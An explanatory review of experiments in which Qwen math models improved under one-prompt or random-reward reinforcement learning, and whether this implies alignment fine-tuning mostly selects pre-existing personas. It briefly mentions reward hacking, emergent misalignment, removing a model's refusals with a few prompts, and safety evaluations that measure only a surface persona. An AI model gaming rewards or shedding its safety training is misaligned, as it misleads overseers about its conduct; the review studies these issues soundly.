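# What reinforcement learning on few prompts and with spurious rewards implies for alignment fine-tuning

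## Background: reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the argument to be tested

Post-training is the last stage in producing an AI assistant. It turns a language model that can continue any text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, disagree about how much this stage adds. It may give the model new abilities and values, or it may mostly pick out ones the model had already learned from its training text. In 2025, several experiments found that models improved sharply at mathematics after training on almost no data or on meaningless rewards. These results persuaded many readers that post-training mostly picks out what is already there. Because the experiments concerned mathematics, extending that conclusion to safety training requires a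 further argument.

### Pretraining, mid-training and post-training

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters so that it predicts the next token across a large and varied body of text, including books, news, code and web forums. Predicting text well can require some understanding of its subject. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To predict the rest well, a model needs some grasp of multi-digit multiplication. Similarly, to continue a forum quarrel, or a scene in which two colleagues want the same job, the model has to represent what the participants want and how they would talk. A persona is a character, with traits and goals,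 that a model can simulate.

Late in pretraining, many developers switch to a more carefully chosen mixture of text, a stage called mid-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a series of phases that refine the quality of the data, adapt the optimisation schedule and extend the length of text the model can handle at once. The term had no standard definition until recently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposes one: an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, on more specialised data such as code, mathematics and instruction-style dialogues, with general text still in the mix. It is simplest to count mid-training as the late part of pretraining, so that a base model is the network after mid-training and before any post-training. This convention matters whenever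 someone claims that an ability "came from pretraining", because a base model may already have been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics in question-and-answer form.

Base models can act as crude assistants without further training. If the input is a transcript in which an assistant has been helpful, a helpful reply is the most probable continuation. Marks and colleagues cite a prompt from 2021 that consisted of fourteen such conversations. Post-training makes this behaviour the default by changing the model's parameters instead of the prompt.

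Training after pretraining uses imitation or reinforcement learning. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good responses and train the model to make each token in them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses, a scorer assigns each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both methods with one formula. Each update is a sum over tokens, and each term is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens come from a fixed data set and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the tokens come from the model, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative.

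A rollout is one response that the model samples during training. Training is on-policy when it uses only responses that the model itself has just produced, not responses from people, another model or an older copy. *DeepSeekMath* compares fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct answers sampled afresh from the model in training. The two methods did about equally well at first, but fresh sampling did better later, once the model in training had drifted from its starting point.

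### From a checked answer to an update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each response. For a mathematics problem, it extracts the final answer, compares it with a reference answer, and assigns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the reasoning that led to the answer. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its scores from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's comparisons between responses. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses the rule-based check instead of a reward model because reward models can lead to reward hacking, in which the trained model finds ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted.

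Both of the headline experiments below used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network to estimate how good a response ought to be, so that training can reinforce whatever does better than expected. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. The advantage of response *i*, in a group of *G* responses with rewards *r*, is

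$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight responses to one problem and two of them reach the correct answer. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. They depend only on how the rewards compare within the group, so they stay the same when wrong answers get −1 instead of 0, as in *DAPO*.

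Rare outcomes get more weight. If only one response in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38; if seven are correct, the one failure gets −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, since dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions where the responses nearly all get the same reward. One proposal removes the division, but this puts less weight on hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the ones the model can learn most from.

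When only the final answer is rewarded, every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound piece of algebra, a lucky guess or a habit of phrasing.

When all the rewards in a group are identical, the numerator is zero for every response. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, and every advantage is zero. The model can therefore learn from the verifier's reward only on problems where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *DAPO* discards groups with identical rewards and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that very hard and very easy problems usually produce identical rewards. With eight responses per group, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred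 attempts will fail every time in about 92% of groups, and a model that solves it nine times in ten will succeed every time in about 43%.

GRPO also inherits from PPO a clipped probability ratio, which is the probability that the updated model gives a token divided by the probability that the sampling model gave it. Once the ratio has moved outside a fixed band (commonly 0.8 to 1.2) in the direction that the advantage favours, the update stops pushing the token further. *DAPO* shows that under this limit a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the next round of sampling, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty. This asymmetry becomes important when the rewards are random.

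Many versions of reinforcement learning for language models add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the penalty helps adjust the model's behavior without changing the rest of the model too much. *DAPO* omits the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from where it started.

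None of these steps depends on the reward being correct. If a coin toss gave a 1 to two responses out of eight, those two would get +1.73 and the other six −0.58, the same values as if an accurate reward had picked those two.

### Two results in mathematics

The main experiments use models from Qwen2.5-Math, a family of openly available models that Alibaba built for mathematics. The main benchmark is MATH-500, a set of 500 problems drawn from a larger collection of competition mathematics.

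Few-prompt RL means reinforcement learning on one or a handful of prompts, each sampled many times. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score they got by training on 1,209 problems.

A spurious reward has little, no or negative correlation with what its designers want to measure, and a random reward is a spurious reward with no correlation. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points using correct rewards.

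*Mirage or Method?* groups these results with other counterintuitive reports about reinforcement learning on language models, including the claim that training only on negative samples can match much more elaborate reward methods.

### The argument

Alignment fine-tuning is post-training that targets a model's conduct, such as honesty, care about risks, and refusal to help with serious harm, more than its skill. No existing program can check honesty the way one can check a sum, so the rewards come from reward models or written criteria, but the training method is largely the same as for math. Readers who apply the results from math training to alignment fine-tuning reason roughly as follows.

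1. Tiny or uninformative rewards change a model's behaviour broadly.
2. A signal that carries so little information cannot have specified the new behaviour, so the behaviour came from the pretrained model.
3. What holds for mathematical reasoning holds for character and values.

Therefore alignment fine-tuning mostly selects.

In this argument, selection means raising the probability of behaviour that the model could already produce. Creation means producing behaviour that the earlier model could not have produced in any realistic number of samples. The word "mostly" allows for some creation.

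The claim about breadth is that the training must have changed something general in the model, such as how it approaches problems. Scores rose across hundreds of problems on different topics, even though the training used only one problem or rewarded nothing in particular. Storing the answer to one problem would not have that effect.

The claim about where the behaviour came from rests on a rough count of information. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per response. In the worked case above, where a quarter of the responses are correct, the rewards for the whole group of eight carry about 6.5 bits, all concerning which responses ended in the right number. A random reward carries no information about correctness. Instructions for solving competition problems from scratch would fill a textbook, so the argument is that the new behaviour must have come from the base model and not from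 the reward. Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own result, that the reasoning capability is "already buried in the base model".

Marks and colleagues report that some AI developers hold a general version of this view, called post-training as elicitation. For example, a base model trained on both good and bad code can write either, but it often writes bad code because good code is not always the most probable continuation. On this view, post-training draws out the good code more than it teaches it. They also describe, without adopting it, a stricter version in which fine-tuning amounts to conditioning in the sense of probability theory. The base model implicitly represents many hypotheses about what sort of author wrote a text, and each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the weight of those that predicted the opposite.

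That picture makes the step from mathematics to values seem short. A base model that can write in the voice of a careful expert can also write as a flatterer or a crook. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model holds that post-training elicits and refines one such persona, the Assistant. Those who take this step also point to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated settings. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, takes such findings to suggest that the narrow training selects harmful personas, which then determine the model's behaviour across many domains. If so, a model's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways across many situations, resemble its mathematical skill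 in the respect that the argument needs, because a small amount of narrow training can bring out something broad that was already there.

### What people infer from it

Most people who accept the conclusion care about it for what it would mean in practice, and they usually draw three consequences.

One implication is that safety training is easily undone. If it made harmful behaviour less likely but left the underlying ability intact, the model can still produce that behaviour, and a small training signal in the opposite direction should bring it back. Training on one problem was enough to double a mathematics score. By analogy, training on a handful of prompts might be enough to remove a model's refusals without teaching it anything new.

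People also infer that values shift easily by accident. A commenter on *I'm Bearish on Personas for ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post about whether personas can keep artificial superintelligence (ASI) safe, argues that one can push a model's favourite persona around "quite easily" among the personas in its training data. The commenter is referring to deliberate shaping, but if that takes little effort, a faulty reward might also shift the persona unnoticed, perhaps during training on a task unrelated to values.

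Finally, if training has merely made one persona the default, alignment evaluations would measure only how that persona behaves on the test prompts. The other personas the model could adopt would go unmeasured. *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* raises this worry. The post analyses three common alignment techniques, without experiments, and argues that whether they align the model or only its persona depends on how much of the model's behaviour the persona explains. On the selection view, two models could get the same safety score even if one needed far less further training than the other to become harmful.

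## What training on one prompt or with random rewards did

The argument's first premise is that tiny or uninformative rewards change a model's behaviour broadly. Both main experiments support this for Qwen's mathematics models. The support is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, because much of each gain came from the model finishing its answers or more often using a style of working it already tended to use. The same training also did little for models from other families.

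### One problem, copied 128 times

Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a pool of 1,209 competition problems. To choose one problem to train on, they first trained the model on the whole pool for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied during training. The top-ranked problem is easy algebra about the wind pressure on a sail, which varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The model has to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure. The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of this problem, and the model wrote eight responses to each copy, so every training step used 1,024 attempts.

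Training on the algebra problem raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.0%. The better-known MATH-500 score of 73.6% comes from training on a single geometry problem, which raised the average to 35.7%. Training on the whole pool raised it to 35.9%, about the same as either problem alone. For each run, the team reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks themselves, which slightly inflates the results of every run, including the run on the whole pool.

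The model had little to learn from the algebra problem because it could usually solve it already. The answer is the cube root of 2048, about 12.699, and 57.8% of 128 answers sampled from the base model were 12.7 or 12.70. The label in the data set is 12.8, which is slightly wrong, and only 6.3% of the sampled answers matched it. Correcting the label to 12.7 made little difference (73.4% on MATH-500, against 74.8% with the original label, taking the best checkpoint for that benchmark). With a label of 4, which is wrong but which the model sometimes guessed and could learn to produce, the score reached only 57.0%. With an absurdly large number as the label, which the model never produced, it reached 64.4%. The plausible wrong label therefore did more harm than one that never earned a reward, though even with the plausible label the model scored 21 points higher than before training.

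By step 100, the model was solving the training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. The six-benchmark average gained another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the algebra problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. These gains need explaining, because a group of identical rewards gives the model nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues point to the entropy loss in their training objective, which pushes the model to spread its probability over more tokens. The added variety occasionally produces a wrong answer, and a single failure in a group carries a large negative advantage. They conjecture that the training problem then keeps exploration in check, because the model tries new ways of writing and training suppresses those that spoil its solution to that problem. They leave a rigorous test to later work.

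The model eventually overfit, but only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million responses to one algebra problem. Its solutions to that problem became multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but its solutions to the test problems stayed readable, and it scored 74% on MATH-500. Late in training, it also used words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often on test problems, whereas the model trained on the whole pool used them slightly less often.

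Wang and colleagues trained on 14 problems one at a time, and all of them raised the MATH-500 score, 12 of them by at least 28 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points even though they almost never produced a reward, the first because its label was wrong and the second because it was too hard. Scores rose in every topic of the benchmark, and the topic of the training problem did little to predict which topics improved most. For example, the model scored 66.1% on number theory after training on one number theory problem and 82.3% after training on a precalculus problem. Outside mathematics the change was much smaller. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 30.2% to 32.2% with the algebra problem and to 33.4% with the geometry problem.

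### How much of the gain is format

Scores that rise in every topic could mean that the model reasons better about mathematics, or that training removed a fault that had lowered its scores in every topic. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did have such a fault. Before training, about 40% of its responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, and only about 60% contained a boxed final answer, which the scoring program checks. In one case, the model copied the question and then printed "Highlight" repeatedly without reaching an answer.

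To measure how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced the correctness reward with a format reward, which gave a 1 to any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong. With this reward, the model trained on the algebra problem reached 65.4% on MATH-500 and 29.2% on the six-benchmark average. A reward that ignores correctness can therefore produce about 29 of the 37 points gained on MATH-500 and about two-thirds of the gain on the average. The format reward worked about equally well on the whole pool, so it can also produce much of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning on this model.

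The untrained model's format problem was more often failing to reach an answer than writing a correct one outside the box. To check for correct answers outside the box, Wang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere. The untrained model scored 35.8% by this test and 36.0% by the usual one, so the usual test missed hardly any correct answers. By step 60 of training, 97% of responses had a boxed answer and accuracy had risen to 69.8%. Over the next 1,800 steps, the share of boxed answers rose no further, and accuracy rose only to 74.0%. Those last four points are the best candidate for an improvement in reasoning itself.

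Training on the entropy loss alone, with no reward, raised the model's score to 63.4% in 20 steps, but further training made its output random and its score fell to zero. The peak is close to the result with the format reward, and Wang and colleagues suspect that both gains have the same cause. They also cut the algebra problem down to its last step, "Calculate the cube root of 2048". Training on this version with the reward for correctness brought the model to 65.4% on MATH-500, no better than with the format reward. Rewarding correct answers seems to have improved on the format reward only when the problem took several steps to solve, though this rests on a single comparison.

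### Random and wrong rewards

Wang and colleagues also found that training still worked with many wrong labels. The model reached 67.8% on MATH-500 even after they gave 90% of the problems in the pool random wrong answers. Shao and colleagues kept an ordinary training set of many competition problems and varied the reward rule. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and they trained it for 300 steps under each rule.

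| Reward | Which responses earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | Those that matched the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | Those that matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

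The wrong-label reward still carries some information. The wrong answers came from the model's own majority votes, so they were plausible, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close enough to the correct answer to reward reasoning that was mostly sound. A response also had to reach a definite answer to be rewarded. The random reward has neither feature, so it is the cleanest test. The team repeated it with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and the score rose by 15 to 20 points each time, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, as expected.

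The version of the paper that Shao and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 repeats the figures for true and random rewards. However, the order of the weaker rewards depends on when training stops. At step 150, the model trained with the format reward scored 71.4% and the one trained with random rewards scored 65.0%. The gains in the table give the opposite order, with 63.2% for the format reward and 70.8% for random rewards.

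The gains also varied more between rewards on newer problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than every tested model's training data, the true reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is one reason to suspect that the model's pretraining data included some of the older problems.

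Shao and colleagues then looked at how training had changed the responses. Before training, 65.0% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the output it predicted. The team call this code reasoning. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly and reached 95.6%. Under true rewards it rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

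Problems on which the model switched from words to code account for 58.3% of its gain, averaged over the different rewards. Further experiments suggest that the switch helped cause the gain. When the team rewarded any response that contained the word "python", more than 99% of answers included code within 20 steps, and the score rose. The format reward stopped helping when the team gave it only to responses without Python. The wrong-label reward still worked on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues mention that training may also have encouraged the model to repeat itself less, which fits the rambling that Wang and colleagues found in the smaller model.

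### Llama, OLMo and models that have already had post-training

Shao and colleagues also tested the same rewards on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved when the reward carried information about correctness, while OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with true rewards. Spurious rewards nearly always left these models' performance unchanged or made it worse.

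These models lacked the habit that helped Qwen. Neither OLMo2-7B nor Llama3.1-8B-Instruct wrote any code on MATH-500, and when the team made the Llama model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2 used code in 98.0% of its answers, but was right about half as often when it used code as when it didn't. Making an existing habit more common raises the score only if answers that use it are more often correct. A falling score is also a change in behaviour, so the Llama and OLMo results do not count wholly against the premise. The runs in which the score hardly changed are harder to reconcile with it.

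Training on one problem had similar limits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on the algebra problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500 and from 17.5% to 19.0% on the six-benchmark average. Training on the full pool of 1,209 problems raised the scores to 43.2% and 19.8%, so one problem matched the full pool here because neither helped much. Almost every run on this model began to deteriorate before step 200. When Shao and colleagues tried one-problem training on a wider range of models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often had no effect on others.

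Models that have already had post-training also gain less. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant, scored 73.4% before Wang and colleagues trained it on the algebra problem and 74.6% after. Shao and colleagues likewise found that models already trained with reinforcement learning improved very little under nearly any reward. The large gains came in base models, whose bad habits nobody had yet corrected.

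### One problem and many subjects

Mathematics alone is a narrow test of whether training on one problem improves a model broadly. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, on single problems and tested it on a wider range of subjects. They trained for 140 steps, with 16 responses to each copy of the problem. The problem that worked best describes a short piece of DNA and asks how many photons of violet light would supply enough energy to break all of its hydrogen bonds (the answer is 2). They had strong language models write around 500 candidate problems and chose this one because it draws on the widest range of mathematical skills.

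The model's average score across eight groups of subjects rose from 6.4% to 30.8%, compared with 19.5% after training on 8,000 mathematics problems. Much of this rise depends on a very low starting score. On a sample of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, Li and colleagues measured the untrained model at 4.7%, which is worse than guessing, and the trained model at 38.4%. On the full test, the scores were 30.3% and 37.6%. The gain was therefore 34 points on the sample and 7 on the full test, almost entirely because the untrained model's scores differed. On the full version of SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the score rose from 16.8% to 21.7%.

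Gains of five to seven points from a single problem are still notable, and they exceed the gains from the 8,000 mathematics problems on the same two tests. But the choice of problem matters far more here than within mathematics. Training on the sail problem from Wang and colleagues left the model at 29.7% on MMLU-Pro and 16.7% on SuperGPQA, slightly below where it started. Training on one geometry problem cut its MATH-500 score from 54.8% to 26.6%.

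Li and colleagues also tried OctoThinker-8B, a model made from Llama 3.2 by mid-training on long reasoning texts. Training on the DNA problem raised its MATH-500 score from 8.6% to 14.0%, while training on 8,000 mathematics problems raised it to 73.0%. The DNA problem also raised its MMLU-Pro score from 0.4% to 33.0%, but a score of 0.4% on a multiple-choice test means the model hardly ever gave a usable answer, and learning to give one would account for much of the increase.

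### Were the starting scores too low?

Critics have raised the same objection to the mathematics results. One critique reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about 64% on MATH-500 before any training, whereas Shao and colleagues report 49.4%. In their own experiments, making the untrained model begin with the sentence about Python raised its score to 64.4%, and even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could produce a large improvement. Li and colleagues report 68.6% for the same untrained model, but their table gives an identical figure for a larger model, so one of the two may be a copying error.

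If the starting point is 64.4%, true rewards added 14.1 points, wrong labels 9.1 and random rewards 6.4, while the format reward added nothing. The gain from random rewards is then a little under half the gain from true rewards, compared with about three-quarters in the original figures. This correction probably understates the gains from training, because the untrained model gets a helpful prompt while the trained models get the standard one.

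Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison for one-problem training by putting the algebra problem in the prompt, with a solution the model itself had written, and doing no training. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem. For this model, training therefore improved the score by about four points more than showing it one worked example did. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 59.0% with the example in its prompt and 72.8% with training, a gap of about 14 points.

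These corrections reduce how much mathematics we should think the models learned. They weaken the premise less, because it is about behaviour, and under the standard prompt the untrained model did ramble while the trained one did not. But if one sentence in the prompt can produce most of a change, training did not need to alter the model very deeply to produce it.

### How far the first premise holds

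The premise is best supported for Qwen2.5-Math base models on competition mathematics, where training on one problem raised scores in every topic. The evidence for random rewards is narrower. Shao and colleagues saw clear gains on the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models from every reward except the random one, and even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B responded to random rewards slowly and gained only 4.9 points on AMC, another competition benchmark. "Tiny" refers only to the number of different prompts, since training used more than a million scored attempts at the one problem.

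All three teams measured performance on questions with a checkable answer, mostly in mathematics and science. On such questions, a small or uninformative training signal can change how a Qwen base model approaches a whole class of problems. The teams did not test whether such a signal can also change a model's honesty or its willingness to refuse a request, so the first premise extends to those traits only when combined with the third.

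## Why rewards without information can change a model

The argument's second premise is that a signal with so little information cannot have specified the new behaviour, so the behaviour must have come from the pretrained model. Random rewards are the cleanest test of this because they contain no information about correctness. But the premise doesn't explain why training on them improves the score. Rewards that favour no particular behaviour should not push the model in any consistent direction, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points. Some researchers attribute the gain to a quirk of the training algorithm, others to memorised test problems, and others to the starting model, either how good it already is or how readily it improves.

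### Why coin tosses should cancel out

In GRPO, the advantages within a group always add up to zero. If a coin toss sets each reward, nothing distinguishes one response from another, so they all have the same expected advantage. Equal numbers that add up to zero must each be zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[A_1] = \dots = \mathbb{E}[A_G] \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \mathbb{E}[A_i] = 0$$

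This cancellation holds for any coin, including the biased ones that Shao and colleagues tried. With a fair coin, for example, two particular responses out of eight getting a 1 and the other six a 0 is as likely as the reverse, which would flip the sign of every advantage. On average, training therefore pushes each response up as much as down, whether it is correct or incorrect.

The individual pushes are still real. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, calculate both the average and the spread of the updates that random rewards produce. For a fair coin and a fixed prompt, the average is zero and the spread is

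$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{1 - 2^{1-G}}{G}\, F$$

where *ĝ* is the direction of one update, *G* is the group size, and *F* (the Fisher information matrix) records how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities of the model's own responses. The model therefore takes a random walk. The reward has no influence on which directions the steps favour, but the model and the prompt do, because both enter into *F*.

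A random walk can change a model's average behaviour even when its steps average to zero. Suppose a step in one direction raises the share of answers containing Python by five points, and an equally likely step in the opposite direction lowers it by three. The share then rises by one point on average. This effect grows with the square of the step size, and it does not necessarily improve the score. Real optimisers also rescale each update according to earlier ones, so the average step may not be exactly zero.

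The calculation shows that the model cannot have learned from the rewards which answers were right. Either something in the algorithm prevents the cancellation, or random changes to the starting model often raise its score.

### A bias from clipping

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping keeps the upward and downward pushes from cancelling out. Clipping usually stops the push on a token once its probability reaches 1.2 or 0.8 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping only limits its fall, at 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both its limits, 0.024 and 0.016. Clipping therefore cuts short some of the downward pushes on likely tokens but none of the upward ones, which makes those tokens more likely overall.

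The bias strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, right or wrong. In Qwen2.5-Math, that includes writing Python, which correlated with better results. Llama and OLMo had no comparable tendency to strengthen. The main appeal of this explanation is that it accounts for both the gain in Qwen and the lack of one in the other two.

It also predicts that the gain should disappear without clipping. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same Qwen model on random rewards with and without clipping. The runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, while clipping could lead to a decline. Clipping, when on, affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. The team copied the settings of Shao and colleagues, except that they added an instruction to the prompt to put the final answer in a box. Qwen2.5-Math is very sensitive to its prompt,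 so its initial behaviour probably differed somewhat between the two studies.

Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on the size of the bias. For responses of 4,096 tokens and the rate of clipping they observed, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it. This bound is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, and a small push that always goes the same way can overtake much larger random ones after a few hundred steps.

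Other runs also suggest that random rewards can raise scores without clipping. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. In one set of experiments by Mao and colleagues, no token's probability moved far enough to reach the clipping limit, yet 5 of the 15 random-reward runs with four responses per group gained more than ten points. None of the 15 runs with eight responses per group gained that much. Mao and colleagues also point out that Shao and colleagues themselves saw an occasional high-scoring run without clipping.

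Clipping is therefore not necessary for every gain. It may still make gains more reliable, since it keeps individual updates from growing too large. Without clipping, the distilled Llama model's updates exploded around step 150 and its score fell sharply.

### Entropy and the strength of the model

Chen and colleagues think clipping mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible responses. In their random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

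Random rewards can change a model's entropy even though the updates average to zero. Chen and colleagues show this in the simplest case, where a model chooses between two options and trains without clipping. Its entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, and rises if the probability is higher. So a fairly undecided model tends to become more decided, even though the rewards favour neither option.

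Making a model more confident in the answers it already favors could raise its score. A model that solves a problem in 60% of its attempts would solve it nearly every time if it settled on its most common answer. Several teams have improved models by training them to be more confident, without telling them which answers were right. But greater confidence may not explain every gain. The runs without clipping improved while entropy was rising, and Wang and colleagues saw a gain from the entropy loss alone, which spreads probability more evenly.

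A model can also settle on the wrong answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced their training problems with harder ones from past AIME competitions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fluctuated for 20 passes through the data without improving much. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama, made steady early gains on the same problems. The team concludes that performance depends on how strong the model is on the given problems, and that entropy does not determine it in either direction.

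Their argument for this counts how much a random reward misdirects. Suppose a model answers correctly in 12 of 16 attempts. Measured from the group average, a true reward gives the 12 correct responses a combined score of 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3. A random reward gives them zero on average. The shortfall, which the paper calls damage, has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

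for *n_c* correct responses out of *G*. It is largest, at 4, when half of the 16 responses are correct, and it drops to about 0.9 when 15 are. Its variance shrinks in the same proportion. This fits what the team saw in training, where the scores of models that began near 70% moved smoothly and those of models that began near 50% jumped about.

However, the formula is symmetrical, so the damage is just as small for a model with one correct response in 16 as for a model with 15. Chen and colleagues separate the two cases by the type of error. In a strong model, more of the damage comes from correct responses that receive no reward, and less from incorrect responses that receive one.

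A more basic problem is that this account explains why random rewards should disturb strong models less, but not why they should help. However strong the model, the expected damage equals the full benefit a true reward would have brought, so random rewards give correct responses no net support on average.

The experimental support is suggestive. With clipping on, the distilled Llama model gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much, and ordinary Llama base models reliably get worse. But besides being stronger than ordinary Llama, the distilled model had already trained on another model's long worked solutions, so its gain could come from habits it learned there.

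### Test problems the model had already seen

The score may also have risen because the model remembered test problems, perhaps with their solutions, from its training data, a problem called contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by cutting problems short and checking whether a model could supply the missing text word for word. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7, while Llama3.1-8B invented a different question.

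The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after reading the first 60% of it.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

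Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. This pattern is hard to explain except by contamination of the older test sets.

That shows the model had seen the test, but not whether memory produced the gains. To find out, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, which no model can have seen before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions under different rewards. Rewarding correct answers improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that the gains came from contamination rather than general mathematical strength, since a strong model should have gained from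 random rewards here too.

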